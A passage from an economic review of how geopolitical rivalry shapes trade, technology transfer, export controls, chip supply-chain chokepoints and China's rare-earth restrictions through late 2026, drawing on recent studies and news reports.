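Politics could reduce trade much further, as it did during the Cold War. According to Gopinath and colleagues, trade between the Western and Eastern blocs from 1947 to 1990 was about 67 percent lower, relative to trade within them, than it had been before. The recent gap is 11 percent. But the Cold War gap took at least five years to become pronounced, and its first years do not look significantly different from the years after 2022. Countries also have much more to lose now, because world goods trade has recently been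 equal to about 44 percent of GDP, compared with about 12 percent at the start of the Cold War.

China's trade fits poorly with the view that political distance strongly reduces trade. *Understanding Trade Fragmentation* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025) studies 45 countries over successive ten-year periods. When China is included, politically distant countries did not trade noticeably less with each other until after the invasion of Ukraine, but when it is excluded, that pattern appears by the mid-2000s. Chinese exporters kept selling more to politically distant countries, while most other countries' exporters turned towards friendlier ones. Over the past decade, imports from China rose relative to GDP in the European Union, Britain and Canada but fell in the United States.

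Trade in the other direction fits the strong reading better. China's imports from advanced economies have fallen sharply as a share of its GDP, despite the size and skills of the Chinese market. Airaudo and colleagues link the fall partly to Beijing's politically motivated drive for self-reliance. They also link it to a change in what China buys abroad, which now matches the export strengths of advanced economies less closely. Such a change can come from ordinary industrial development as well as from politics.

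### High-technology goods

Total trade includes goods such as wheat and shoes, so it could hide a stronger effect on technology. Airaudo and colleagues found that political distance reduces trade in high-technology goods more than trade in low-technology goods, and that the gap has widened in recent years. Several of the same researchers had found the opposite in earlier work, which divided the world into two blocs and compared trade before and after the invasion of Ukraine. The newer estimate uses degrees of political distance instead of two blocs and allows changes to build up gradually. This is a better use of the data, but the finding is not yet firm because it depends on the method.

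Fan, Wo and Xiang's results by industry suggest that the effects are mainly in manufacturing, and they are largest in the group that includes machinery, electronics and transport equipment. They also found no significant difference in how trade responded between industries that the US government classifies as critical and all the others. If deliberate controls on sensitive technology caused most of the response, trade in the critical industries should have responded more.

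Patro and Santacreu (2026) examined export controls in *Geopolitical Distance and Targeted Trade*, using records of government measures on individual products. The controls formally cover a broad range of goods, but in economic terms they fall mostly on high-value trade, and they fall disproportionately on high-technology products. Their link with political distance is strongest for high-technology trade between rivals, and they do not become steadily more common as two countries grow further apart politically.

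This pattern supports the policy reading of the claim, that geopolitical risk drives what governments decide. Governments are restricting valuable trade, especially in advanced goods that rivals would buy. The focus on valuable trade may partly reflect that officials have little reason to restrict goods nobody is selling. However, Patro and Santacreu also found that governments organise their controls mainly by product and only secondarily by destination. A rule that covers a machine wherever it goes seems to reflect a judgement about the machine more than about a rival.

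Counts of rules may miss much of the discrimination between countries, though. A listed product often needs a licence for many destinations, and officials can approve a sale to an ally while refusing the same sale to a rival. Licence decisions would show how far politics determines who gets the product.

### What royalty payments can show

A royalty is a payment for the use of someone else's patent or know-how, so royalties paid between countries seem to measure licensed technology directly. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), Lam and Santacreu compared how royalties and goods trade vary with geopolitical distance. They have described the result more cautiously with each revision.

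In their October 2025 abstract, Lam and Santacreu described technology flows as "far more sensitive than goods trade" to political distance and reported that the penalty for distance had grown since 2017. In the February 2026 revision, they wrote only "more sensitive". By the July 2026 revision, they reported that royalties varied with political distance "differently from goods trade", in a way that depends on how well countries enforce intellectual property rights. That wording leaves open whether licensing is more sensitive than goods trade, so the stronger 2025 claim is no longer safe to repeat.

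Royalties are hard to interpret because they combine a price with a quantity:

$$\text{royalties} = \text{price per use} \times \text{amount of use}$$

Suppose a firm licenses a process to ten foreign factories for $1 million each per year. Relations then worsen, and the firm worries that foreign courts will no longer enforce its contracts. It raises the price to $1.25 million to cover the risk, and two factories give up their licences. The firm still earns $10 million in royalties, but a fifth fewer factories use the technology. In Lam and Santacreu's model, firms also charge different royalties when enforcement weakens, and fewer licensees use the technology under contract.

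Royalties can also fall by more than the use of technology does. If a factory stops paying royalties but keeps using what its engineers have learned, the statistics record a lost transfer even though the knowledge remains in use. Royalties alone, whether falling or stable, are therefore not enough to establish whether the flow of technology to a country has changed.

Tax avoidance can also obscure where a technology came from. *Tax avoidance by redirecting royalty flows*, by Lejour and van 't Riet, describes how large multinationals route royalties through other countries to pay less tax. If an American company's Irish subsidiary collects royalties from a Chinese customer, the payment may appear as one from China to Ireland. A researcher would then compare it with relations between those two countries, although the technology came from the United States.

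Ordinary economic differences also shape licensing. *International Technology Licensing, Intellectual Property Rights, and Tax Havens* (Santacreu, 2023) models royalties among 50 countries between 1996 and 2012 with a gravity equation that includes patent protection and differences in corporate tax. Where legal protection is weak, political risk and the older fear of imitation are hard to separate. A government hostile to the licensor's country may be less willing to punish a local firm for copying, so worse relations raise the licensor's expected loss from imitation, the $L$ in the efficiency benchmark.

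### Inventors who work together

Patents list where their inventors live, so they can show whether people in rival countries still do research together. Koski (2026), in *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, studied 106,117 inventions in 5G mobile networks, which 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8.5 percent of the inventions had inventors in both the United States and China.

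Koski first measured how much each company relied on mixed teams in 2010 and 2011, before the main tensions began. The measure multiplies the two sides' shares of the inventors on a patent. A team split evenly between Americans and Chinese scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and an all-American team scores zero. Koski then multiplied each company's early reliance by a yearly "fragmentation shock", which is larger when joint invention between China and the West falls among companies outside the sample. The estimate depends on whether companies that had relied more on mixed teams cut back more when such teams became less common elsewhere.

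A rise of one standard deviation in the combined measure lowered the probability of collaboration between American and Chinese inventors by 2.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the average. Before 2018, companies that had relied more on mixed teams early on followed similar paths to those that had relied on them less. The two groups diverged only after tensions over 5G escalated, and this timing is the best evidence that politics was responsible.

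However, the shock is a fall in collaboration, not a sanction, a visa rule or any other political event. Koski's main estimate therefore shows that collaboration declined at the most exposed 5G companies when it declined elsewhere, and anything that discouraged mixed teams in general could have caused both declines. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, because the effect was especially pronounced from 2020 to 2022, when China's borders were largely closed. Koski's method removes influences that affected every company equally, but closed borders would have affected companies with many mixed teams the most.

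The decline was also uneven. Chinese companies cut back most consistently, while American companies showed no statistically clear change on any of Koski's measures. Links between European and Chinese inventors did not fall significantly either. A possible explanation is that American restrictions cut companies such as Huawei off from inventors in the United States, but Koski did not test this directly.

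Chinese and Western firms jointly filed fewer than 2 percent of the patents even in the peak year, so most of these mixed teams were not partnerships between rival companies and probably worked inside a single multinational. When such a team disappears from the data, the company may have lost access to its foreign researchers, or it may have moved them. If an engineer moves from a laboratory in California to one in Shenzhen, the team no longer counts as cross-border, but the engineer takes the knowledge to China.

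## Why a government blocks a transfer from which both countries would gain

A company that applies for an export licence usually has a foreign buyer, and both expect to profit. If the government refuses the licence, both countries may end up poorer. The usual justification is security, and it rests on four premises: technology raises a rival's income; the rival can turn that income into arms; the country that owns the technology must then spend more on defence or accept a weaker position in a conflict; and the company making the sale ignores this harm, because it keeps the revenue while the whole country shares the danger. Economists call such harm to people outside a deal an externality.

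### A worked example

Suppose a leading country has an income of 100 and a follower has 40. A transfer of technology would raise these to 104 and 60. Suppose also that the leader expects to lose an amount equal to a share $s$ of the follower's income, because a richer follower is a more dangerous one. The leader then has

$$V = Y_{\text{leader}} - s\,Y_{\text{follower}}$$

If $s$ is 25 percent, the leader has $100 - 10 = 90$ without the transfer and $104 - 15 = 89$ with it. It therefore blocks the transfer, although joint income would have risen by 24. The break-even value of $s$ is the leader's gain divided by the follower's, or $4/20 = 20$ percent. If the sale earned the leader 10 instead of 4, the break-even value would be 50 percent, and a government with the same fears would allow it.

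The leader in this example cares about the follower's income only because the follower may later use it against the leader. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, likewise attributes states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences.

A ban is also a crude remedy here. If the follower paid the leader's government 0.8 for permission, the leader would be back at 90 and the follower would still have 59.2. An export tax could collect this payment. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out the best export taxes on dual-use goods and treat bans as a second-best policy for governments that can only allow a sale or forbid it. In their model, the tax should be higher when more of the good reaches the foreign military, and lower when more returns to domestic buyers inside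 imported products. They give the example of American chips sold to China. For each dollar of chips, about 20 cents' worth goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents' worth comes back to the United States in electronics.

### How well the premises hold

Joint ventures in China provide good evidence that technology enriches a rival. Foreign companies often had to form these ventures, and share technology with them, to gain access to the Chinese market. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses data for 1998 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that formed joint ventures with multinationals to similar companies that never did. The Chinese partners' sales, capital and exports grew strongly afterwards, and their patents came to resemble those of the multinationals. Chinese companies outside the ventures also grew faster in industries with more foreign investment.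 Multinationals may have picked partners that were about to grow anyway, but that would not easily explain why the patents became more similar.

It is less clear whether a richer rival buys more weapons. In the model in *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2020), trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm if the other's level of arms is held fixed. The assumption that trade helps a rival arm is safer for dual-use goods, which can be used directly to make weapons. Alekseev and Lin give the example of computer-controlled machine tools that make parts for both Iskander missiles and golf clubs.

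When a rival arms, the leading country seems to spend more on its own military. Alekseev and Lin found that American military spending fell along with the Eastern bloc's after the Cold War, though by less than one for one. If fear of a rival's strength shapes trade, allies should trade more with each other, since they have less to fear. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, reports that earlier studies disagreed about whether they do. Alekseev and Lin get a clearer result by looking only at dual-use goods. In 1990, countries in the same Cold War bloc traded these goods as if they had a 40 percent subsidy. That preference weakened for decades, until the war in Ukraine reversed half of the decline.

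The last premise, that sellers ignore the risk to security, is mostly an assumption. *Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi, 2026) makes a similar assumption in arguing that private firms ignore the geopolitical effects of foreign ownership. Choi and colleagues have evidence on a commercial version of the problem. American companies did worse in industries with more foreign investment in China, and a company that forms a joint venture has no reason to care about its American competitors' losses. In Choi and colleagues' model, leading companies form far fewer joint ventures when they have to compensate those competitors. But a company that ignores its competitors' lost profits may still care about a military danger, for example if it also sells to the Pentagon.

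### The model of a blocked transfer

The worked example simply assumes that the follower's income harms the leader. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, derive the harm from the two countries' decisions about arms. First the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the follower decides whether to accept. Then each country divides its resources between guns ($G$) and consumer goods ($X$). With probability $\sigma$ there is peace and each country keeps what it has made. Otherwise there is a conflict, in which the countries pool their consumer goods and divide them in proportion to their guns. The expected payoff of country $i$ is

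$$U_i = \sigma X_i + (1-\sigma)\,\frac{G_i}{G_1+G_2}\,(X_1+X_2)$$

Camacho and colleagues call $\sigma$ the security of output. If peace were certain, neither country would build guns and the leader would have no reason to refuse a transfer.

When conflict is possible, better technology for the follower affects the leader in two ways. The follower can produce more consumer goods, so the leader has more to win, but both countries also arm more heavily. A follower that is far behind puts all its resources into guns, so any small improvement in its technology makes the leader worse off. Once the follower is advanced enough to make consumer goods as well, further improvements benefit the leader. This happens when the follower's technology reaches $(1-\sigma)/(3+\sigma)$ of the leader's, or one third if conflict is certain.

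Suppose that conflict is certain, the leader's technology is at 100 and the follower's is at 10. In the model, if the leader shares nothing, its payoff is 53.7 and the follower's is 23.2. If it shares everything it knows, both get 50. The leader therefore refuses, although sharing would raise the joint payoff from 76.8 to 100. If the follower's technology is at 20 instead, the leader gets only 42.0 by refusing, so it agrees to share.

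Whether the leader shares its technology therefore depends on the technology gap, but also on how secure output is and how well the follower can absorb what it receives. The table gives the technology level below which a follower is too far behind for the leader to share, with the leader's level set at 100.

| | Follower can absorb all of the technology | Follower can reach only half the leader's level |
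|---|---|---|
| Conflict certain | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| Even chance of peace | 5.1 | 9.4 |

A leader is more likely to refuse a follower that absorbs technology poorly, because the follower would gain enough to arm itself but not enough to produce much worth winning in a conflict. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, in which the follower is denied technology because it is far behind and therefore stays behind. Better schools or engineers would leave fewer followers in the trap, but the first column shows that some would remain there even if they could absorb everything.

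The model doesn't fit American policy towards China well. It predicts that a leader will refuse technology to countries that are far behind and can't absorb much of it, whereas the United States tightened its controls on a country with a large industrial base and capable engineers. Camacho and colleagues also report that a leader always shares with a follower that has more than three times its resources and can absorb everything. China qualifies if resources are measured by population. The leader gains in that case because it can arm itself and take a share of a much larger output, which is not how American officials think about trade with China. The model shows that a government can rationally refuse a transfer that would raise joint income, but it is less useful for predicting which countries will be refused.

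### The test on patents and sanctions

Camacho and colleagues tested the model on patents that inventors in one country registered in another between 1995 and 2018. They counted countries in the top half of the world's patent distribution as leaders and the rest as followers, and they used sanctions between two countries as a sign of possible conflict. They estimated a gravity equation with much the same adjustments as Fan, Wo and Xiang used.

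Sanctions had no clear effect on patents overall, but the pattern between leaders and followers under sanctions matched the model. Doubling the gap in patents was associated with about 6 percent fewer patents from the leader, holding the follower's own patenting constant. Doubling the follower's own patents, a proxy for its ability to absorb technology, was associated with about 17 percent more patents from the leader.

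These results support the model less strongly than they appear to. The effect of the gap was less than 1 percent until the equation included the follower's ability to absorb technology. When Camacho and colleagues compared only the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter, the effect of that ability was no longer statistically significant. China also contributes little to the test of the model's main prediction. It ranks among the top ten inventors in the sample, so patents going from the United States to China count as transfers between leaders.

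A fall in patents also doesn't show that a government blocked a transfer. US export rules generally exempt published patents, and a company has less reason to register a patent in a country where sanctions stop it from selling. The data also don't separate dual-use technology from civilian technology. For purely civilian technology, Camacho and colleagues' theory implies that the follower, rather than the leader, may refuse the transfer under much the same conditions. Patent counts would look similar whichever country refused.

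### What the government values

Whether controls make sense also depends on what the government wants. In the October 2025 version of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, Lam and Santacreu found that a government that values only its people's consumption has no reason to impose export controls. In their model, a lasting rise in the political distance between the United States and China gave the United States a modest net gain even without controls. If the government also valued national security, which they measured as technological leadership over the rival, controls could be worth their economic cost. If tighter controls made Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy was some restriction but not a complete ban.

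The February 2026 revision kept the main result and stated that intervention makes sense only if a government values leadership as well as efficiency. The summary of the July 2026 revision no longer mentions export controls and reports only that the welfare effects of geopolitical risk are asymmetric, partly because changes in royalties can steer innovation towards the leading country. The conclusion about controls is therefore best cited from the earlier versions.

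In some models, even a government that values only consumption can gain from blocking a transfer. Choi and colleagues assume such a government and calculate that a ban on American joint ventures in China from 1999 would have raised US welfare by 1.2 percent, because each American company in their model ignores the harm it does to its American competitors. The gain depends on the size of the technology gap. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) estimates that the same ban from 2025 would lower US welfare by 0.7 percent, because Chinese companies now have less to learn from American ones.

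A technological lead is an imperfect stand-in for security. A government that values its lead for its own sake can justify holding back a rival's medicines or farm machinery, even if neither has any military use. It also has to decide how much consumption to give up for the lead. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, show that the best US tariff on China depends on how much weight the government gives to geopolitics, since a tariff that slows the spread of technology to China can also weaken American innovation. Alekseev and Lin tried to infer the weight given to security from military budgets, by assuming that the government values the last dollar spent on defence as much as a dollar left with households. They estimated that the United States values winning a possible conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP. The estimate is sensitive to their assumptions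 about existing weapons stocks, and it would be wrong if military budgets are too high or too low.

Even a government that cares greatly about security may have better ways to get it than restricting trade. In Alekseev and Lin's simulations, support for domestic industry was five times as effective as trade policy at improving the military balance, because countries make most of their defence equipment at home.

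### Protectionism, the risk of war and substitutes

A government can invoke security to protect its own companies. Chinese officials have accused the United States of using export controls to hobble China's economy. The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a magazine for American diplomats, replies that the legal basis of the controls is still military technology. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that a 2018 law limits controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims, such as human rights. Both points concern what the law allows, so officials could still have economic motives for using the controls.

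The goods a government controls are evidence of why it controls them. Alekseev and Lin used American defence purchases to measure each good's military use. They included goods that reach the military indirectly as parts, and gave more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Their measure accounted for 85 percent of the variation in which goods security agencies list as dual-use, compared with 35 percent for the share of sales that go directly to the military. That makes it unlikely that the lists were written mainly to protect domestic industry. But goods that are hard to replace are also the most useful for coercing another country, so the measure can't fully distinguish controls meant for defence from controls meant for economic pressure.

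Protectionism through export controls would also have unusual beneficiaries. A tariff on imports helps domestic producers, whereas an export ban deprives them of customers. When Choi and colleagues simulated a ban starting in 1999, the leading American companies' profits fell by 22 percent, while their smaller competitors' profits rose by 4.9 percent and wages rose by 2.9 percent. A government that wanted to protect workers and weaker companies might therefore favour such a ban, but the country's most successful exporters would probably lobby against it.

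A more serious worry is that blocking a transfer makes war more likely. Camacho and colleagues treat the chance of peace as fixed, so the leader can refuse without raising the risk of war. Small changes to that assumption can reverse the decision. Suppose the leader's technology is at 100, the follower's is at 4, and the chance of peace is 50 percent. The leader gets 77.2 by refusing and 75 by sharing. But if refusing lowers the chance of peace to 40 percent, the leader gets only 74.8 by refusing and does better to share.

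Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, explain how economic ties can restrain rivals. In their model, two governments in a dispute negotiate without knowing how costly the other would find a war. Each is tempted to understate its own costs to win concessions, and talks collapse if both understate them too much. Trade between rivals usually makes war more costly and a settlement more likely. Buying less from the rival improves a country's bargaining position, but it also makes both sides less cautious. Mayer and colleagues estimate that the best US tariff on Chinese goods is 8 percent when the risk of war is included and 13 percent when it is ignored. With that risk included, the best tariff returns to 13 percent only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60 percent.

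These estimates are for tariffs on all imports from China. A ban on a few military technologies would sacrifice much less trade, so it should weaken restraint less, and it could deny the rival something that matters in a war. But Mayer and colleagues assume that disputes arise independently of trade policy, whereas a ban on advanced technology can itself cause one.

The rival may also invent a substitute. Suppose that in the worked example the follower eventually reaches an income of 60 without the leader's help. The leader then has $100 - 15 = 85$, less than the 89 it would have had by selling. Blocking the sale gains the leader 1 each year that the follower stays behind and costs it 4 each year after the follower catches up. Over ten years, if later years count as much as earlier ones, the block has to hold for eight years to break even.

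In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, 63 percent, weighted by confidence, agreed that US chip controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years, and 33 percent were uncertain. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, one of those polled, said her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Both can be true, because a country can fall behind for several years while it builds an industry that later competes. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' model, the leading Chinese companies do more research of their own when there are no joint ventures, but China still takes much longer to catch up. A government that expects the greatest danger in the next few years may accept a stronger competitor later in exchange for a lead now, a preference that a simple count of years ahead would miss.

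## Chokepoints and supply-chain policy

To deny a rival something, a government must control a supply that the rival can't replace. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls it can cut others off. Besides a large market share, this requires that substitutes be scarce, that new capacity take years to build, and that the suppliers be subject to the laws of one state, or of a few states that act together.

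China has long made most of the world's laptops, but this gives it little power over buyers. When American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost goods, according to McKinsey figures in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Laptops from Southeast Asia cost 20 percent more on average than the Chinese ones had, but there was no shortage.

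The price of an input is a poor guide to the damage a shortage can do. In May 2025 Ford stopped its Explorer assembly line in Chicago for a week because new Chinese licensing rules had delayed its supply of rare-earth magnets, which are used in the small motors that work brakes, steering and power seats. Homeland Security News Wire's *For Critical Minerals, Money Isn’t the Problem. Commitment Is* notes that a few dollars' worth of magnets had halted production of a $40,000 vehicle.

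### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how trade that benefits everyone can still give a few states power over the rest. Global networks tend to run through a small number of hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny an adversary access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as the condition in which an actor can exploit its position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

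One of Farrell and Newman's two cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Cutting a country off from a hub can make the country harder to monitor, because it no longer sends information through that hub.

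Export licensing can show a government who depends on its country's exports and let it cut them off. Applicants usually have to name the final user and the purpose, so officials learn about these dependencies before they decide whether to refuse a licence. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure to Chinese minerals, argues that Beijing used its rare-earth licences to map its adversaries' defence suppliers.

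### The AI chip supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone.

| Stage | Main suppliers | States with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and others | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML only | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, and the United States through American tools |
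| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Gallium and refined rare earths | Chinese producers | China |

Design is probably the weakest of these chokepoints. Nvidia dominates it, largely because developers have built their programs around its software, but several other American companies design AI chips, and so does Huawei in China.

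Lithography is the strongest chokepoint. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A factory without one can expose the wafer repeatedly with older equipment, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

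Making the best chips takes more than ASML's machines. Samsung and Intel have bought the same equipment and still trail TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading processors to other companies' designs. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, attribute Taiwan's power over many other countries to its dominance in semiconductors and similar sectors, more than to its total exports or the size of its economy. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but this would only slightly offset the loss of its Taiwanese factories.

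A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory speeds up delivery by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Two of its three main makers are South Korean, so an American ban needs South Korea's cooperation or a rule that applies to foreign companies. Packaging, which joins the memory and processor on one base, has often been in short supply during the AI boom, but companies can add packaging lines much faster than they can copy an ASML machine.

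China's power lies in raw materials, but it varies greatly by material. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which goes mainly into chips, but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that gallium prices outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times their level at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. That gap would have closed if traders could easily have moved gallium out through third countries.

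Control of the finished chips is also concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI systems. The paper also treats access to the models themselves as something a producing state can now withdraw.

### Why leverage rises steeply and fades with use

Liu and Yang measure a country's power over a trading partner by asking how much more the partner depends on it than the reverse, and how hard the goods are to replace. In symbols, the power of country $n$ over country $i$ is

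$$P_{n \to i} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m^k_{in} - m^k_{ni}}{\varepsilon_k}$$

$m^k_{in}$ is the share of country $i$'s imports in sector $k$ that comes from $n$, and $m^k_{ni}$ is the share of $n$'s imports in that sector that comes from $i$. The elasticity $\varepsilon_k$ is high when buyers can switch suppliers easily. If $n$ supplies 80 percent of $i$'s imports of a mineral with an elasticity of 2 and buys none of it from $i$, the mineral contributes $0.8/2 = 0.40$ before averaging. The same share of a product with an elasticity of 5 contributes 0.16.

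This measure treats a rise from 40 to 50 percent of supply like a rise from 89 to 99 percent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, argue instead that power increases disproportionately as a state approaches control of the entire supply. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If a supplier with share $s$ disappears, the cost of the input to the buyer is multiplied by $(1-s)^{-1/\varepsilon}$:

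| Share lost | Rise in cost, hard to replace ($\varepsilon = 2$) | Rise in cost, easier to replace ($\varepsilon = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 124% | 38% |
| 90% | 216% | 58% |
| 99% | 900% | 151% |

In the middle column, reducing a supplier's share from 99 to 90 percent cuts the damage from 900 to 216 percent. The same nine-point reduction from a share of 50 percent cuts the damage only from 41 to 30 percent. This is why Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, with little loss of trade overall. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices, so it understates the damage in the first months of an embargo.

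A threat to cut off supply also gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. Suppose an embargo would cost a country $1 billion, and keeping a more expensive second supplier in business would cost $50 million a year. The second supplier is worth paying for only if the chance of an embargo is above 5 percent a year. Governments may doubt the risk is that high until an embargo happens, and then many will pay. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant power can gain by committing to limit coercion, because other countries then stay in its network. Without such a commitment, each country protects itself separately, and together they fragment trade more than is good for them.

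There is good evidence that trade leverage affects diplomacy. Using 19 million recorded events from 2001 to 2021, Liu and Yang found that a rise of one standard deviation in one country's trade power over another was followed by 38 percent more contact between their governments the next year, including talks, appeals and threats. The result held when they predicted each country's power from what its partners had imported before 2000 and how its exports later grew elsewhere, so diplomacy is unlikely to have caused the change in trade. However, they couldn't tell whether the weaker side conceded more than it would have otherwise.

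They also looked at close elections that soured relations with another country. The other country typically responded by increasing its power over the one that had held the election, mostly by importing less from it. This supports the weak reading of the claim about politics, because governments and firms were adjusting trade to political risk before anyone had cut them off.

### Rare earths from 2010 to the Busan truce

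Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Small amounts of the heavier ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, let magnets keep their strength when hot. Processing is a tighter chokepoint than mining. China mined about 70 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025 but refined 85 percent, and in 2024 it made 94 percent of the strongest type of magnet, according to official estimates collected in Hindustan Times' *China’s lead in critical minerals*.

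In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40 percent. During a territorial dispute that year it also halted shipments to Japan, which bought about 87 percent of its critical minerals from China, according to Liu and Yang. Prices surged, but users soon redesigned products to need less of the metals and found other supplies (*The rare-earth game*, The Business Times). Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that the restrictions led to a surge of innovation in industries outside China that depend on rare earths, and that those industries' exports also grew. China abolished the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

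The episode only partly supports the common claim that embargoes defeat themselves. Foreign companies learned to use rare earths more sparingly, but they did not build a refining industry to rival China's, whose share of refining was still 90 percent in 2023. New mines elsewhere made little money as long as Chinese metal remained available. A dominant supplier can protect its position by selling cheaply, so its leverage may recover after an embargo.

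China again restricted mineral exports after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it required licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Over the next eight months, China shipped 17 tons of yttrium, one of the seven, to the United States, compared with 333 tons in the previous eight months, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Aircraft engine makers, which use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, began to ration it.

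On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider export controls. They would have covered magnets made abroad if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the magnets' value (Evenett 2026, *Divide and Rule?*). China copied this approach from an American method of controlling foreign goods made with American technology. The controls also restricted the know-how for refining and magnet-making, which would have made it harder for other countries to build their own industry.

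Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to issue general licences. The United States postponed for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries, adding thousands of Chinese firms. That postponement is the clearest sign that China used the minerals to win a concession on technology.

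### Who received the metals

Evenett compared Chinese exports in the six months after the truce with the same period in each of the previous four years. China shipped more magnets worldwide than in any of those years, but its shipments to the United States were 9 percent below the four-year average. Ordinary economics doesn't easily explain why such a large and rich customer received less while almost everyone else received more. Evenett is cautious about trade data, and American demand may have fallen, but the pattern looks political.

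It doesn't follow political distance, though. China was in a dispute with Japan over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, yet its magnet shipments to Japan ran 50 percent above their average. Evenett suggests that China was punishing the United States for the 2025 trade war and rewarding restraint elsewhere. But Jessica DiCarlo, a geographer interviewed on Trivium China Podcast's *China’s Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn’t As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*, doubts that Beijing can simply switch shipments on and off, since provinces, local officials and firms all affect what leaves the country.

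A later analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, is much gloomier. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), it found that American rare-earth imports were nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions and that Japan was the other main victim. The studies differ partly because they count different materials. Evenett leaves out oxides and compounds, and found that no yttrium metal reached the United States after the truce, while CSIS's earlier report records 20 tons of yttrium in February 2026 alone, presumably in other forms. Evenett's data also end in April, and China may have tightened supplies to Japan since then.

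Figures for raw metals can also mislead. Before the restrictions, the United States imported only traces of raw dysprosium and terbium because it had few factories that could use them, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. Most of both metals arrived inside finished products. Magnet shipments are therefore a better measure of how American manufacturers are faring, and those to the United States fell by 22 percent in the year to April 2026.

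### After the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), the day's talks produced no new agreement on rare earths. China extended its existing suspensions by about two months, once shortly before the meeting and once after it.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
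|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rules, including those on foreign-made magnets (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to US military users | In force |

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who stresses that the general licensing requirements remain. American expectations have fallen accordingly. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that the White House announced in October 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but by May 2026 reported only a promise to address shortages. According to AsiaOne's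 *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026), American officials were still pressing Beijing in early November to keep the commitments it made in Busan.

China's leverage has limits too. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its rules on chips for overseas data centres that Chinese companies use. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of the gallium ban eight days after the American rule. Beijing may be saving the threat for the negotiations in January, when the wider truce expires.

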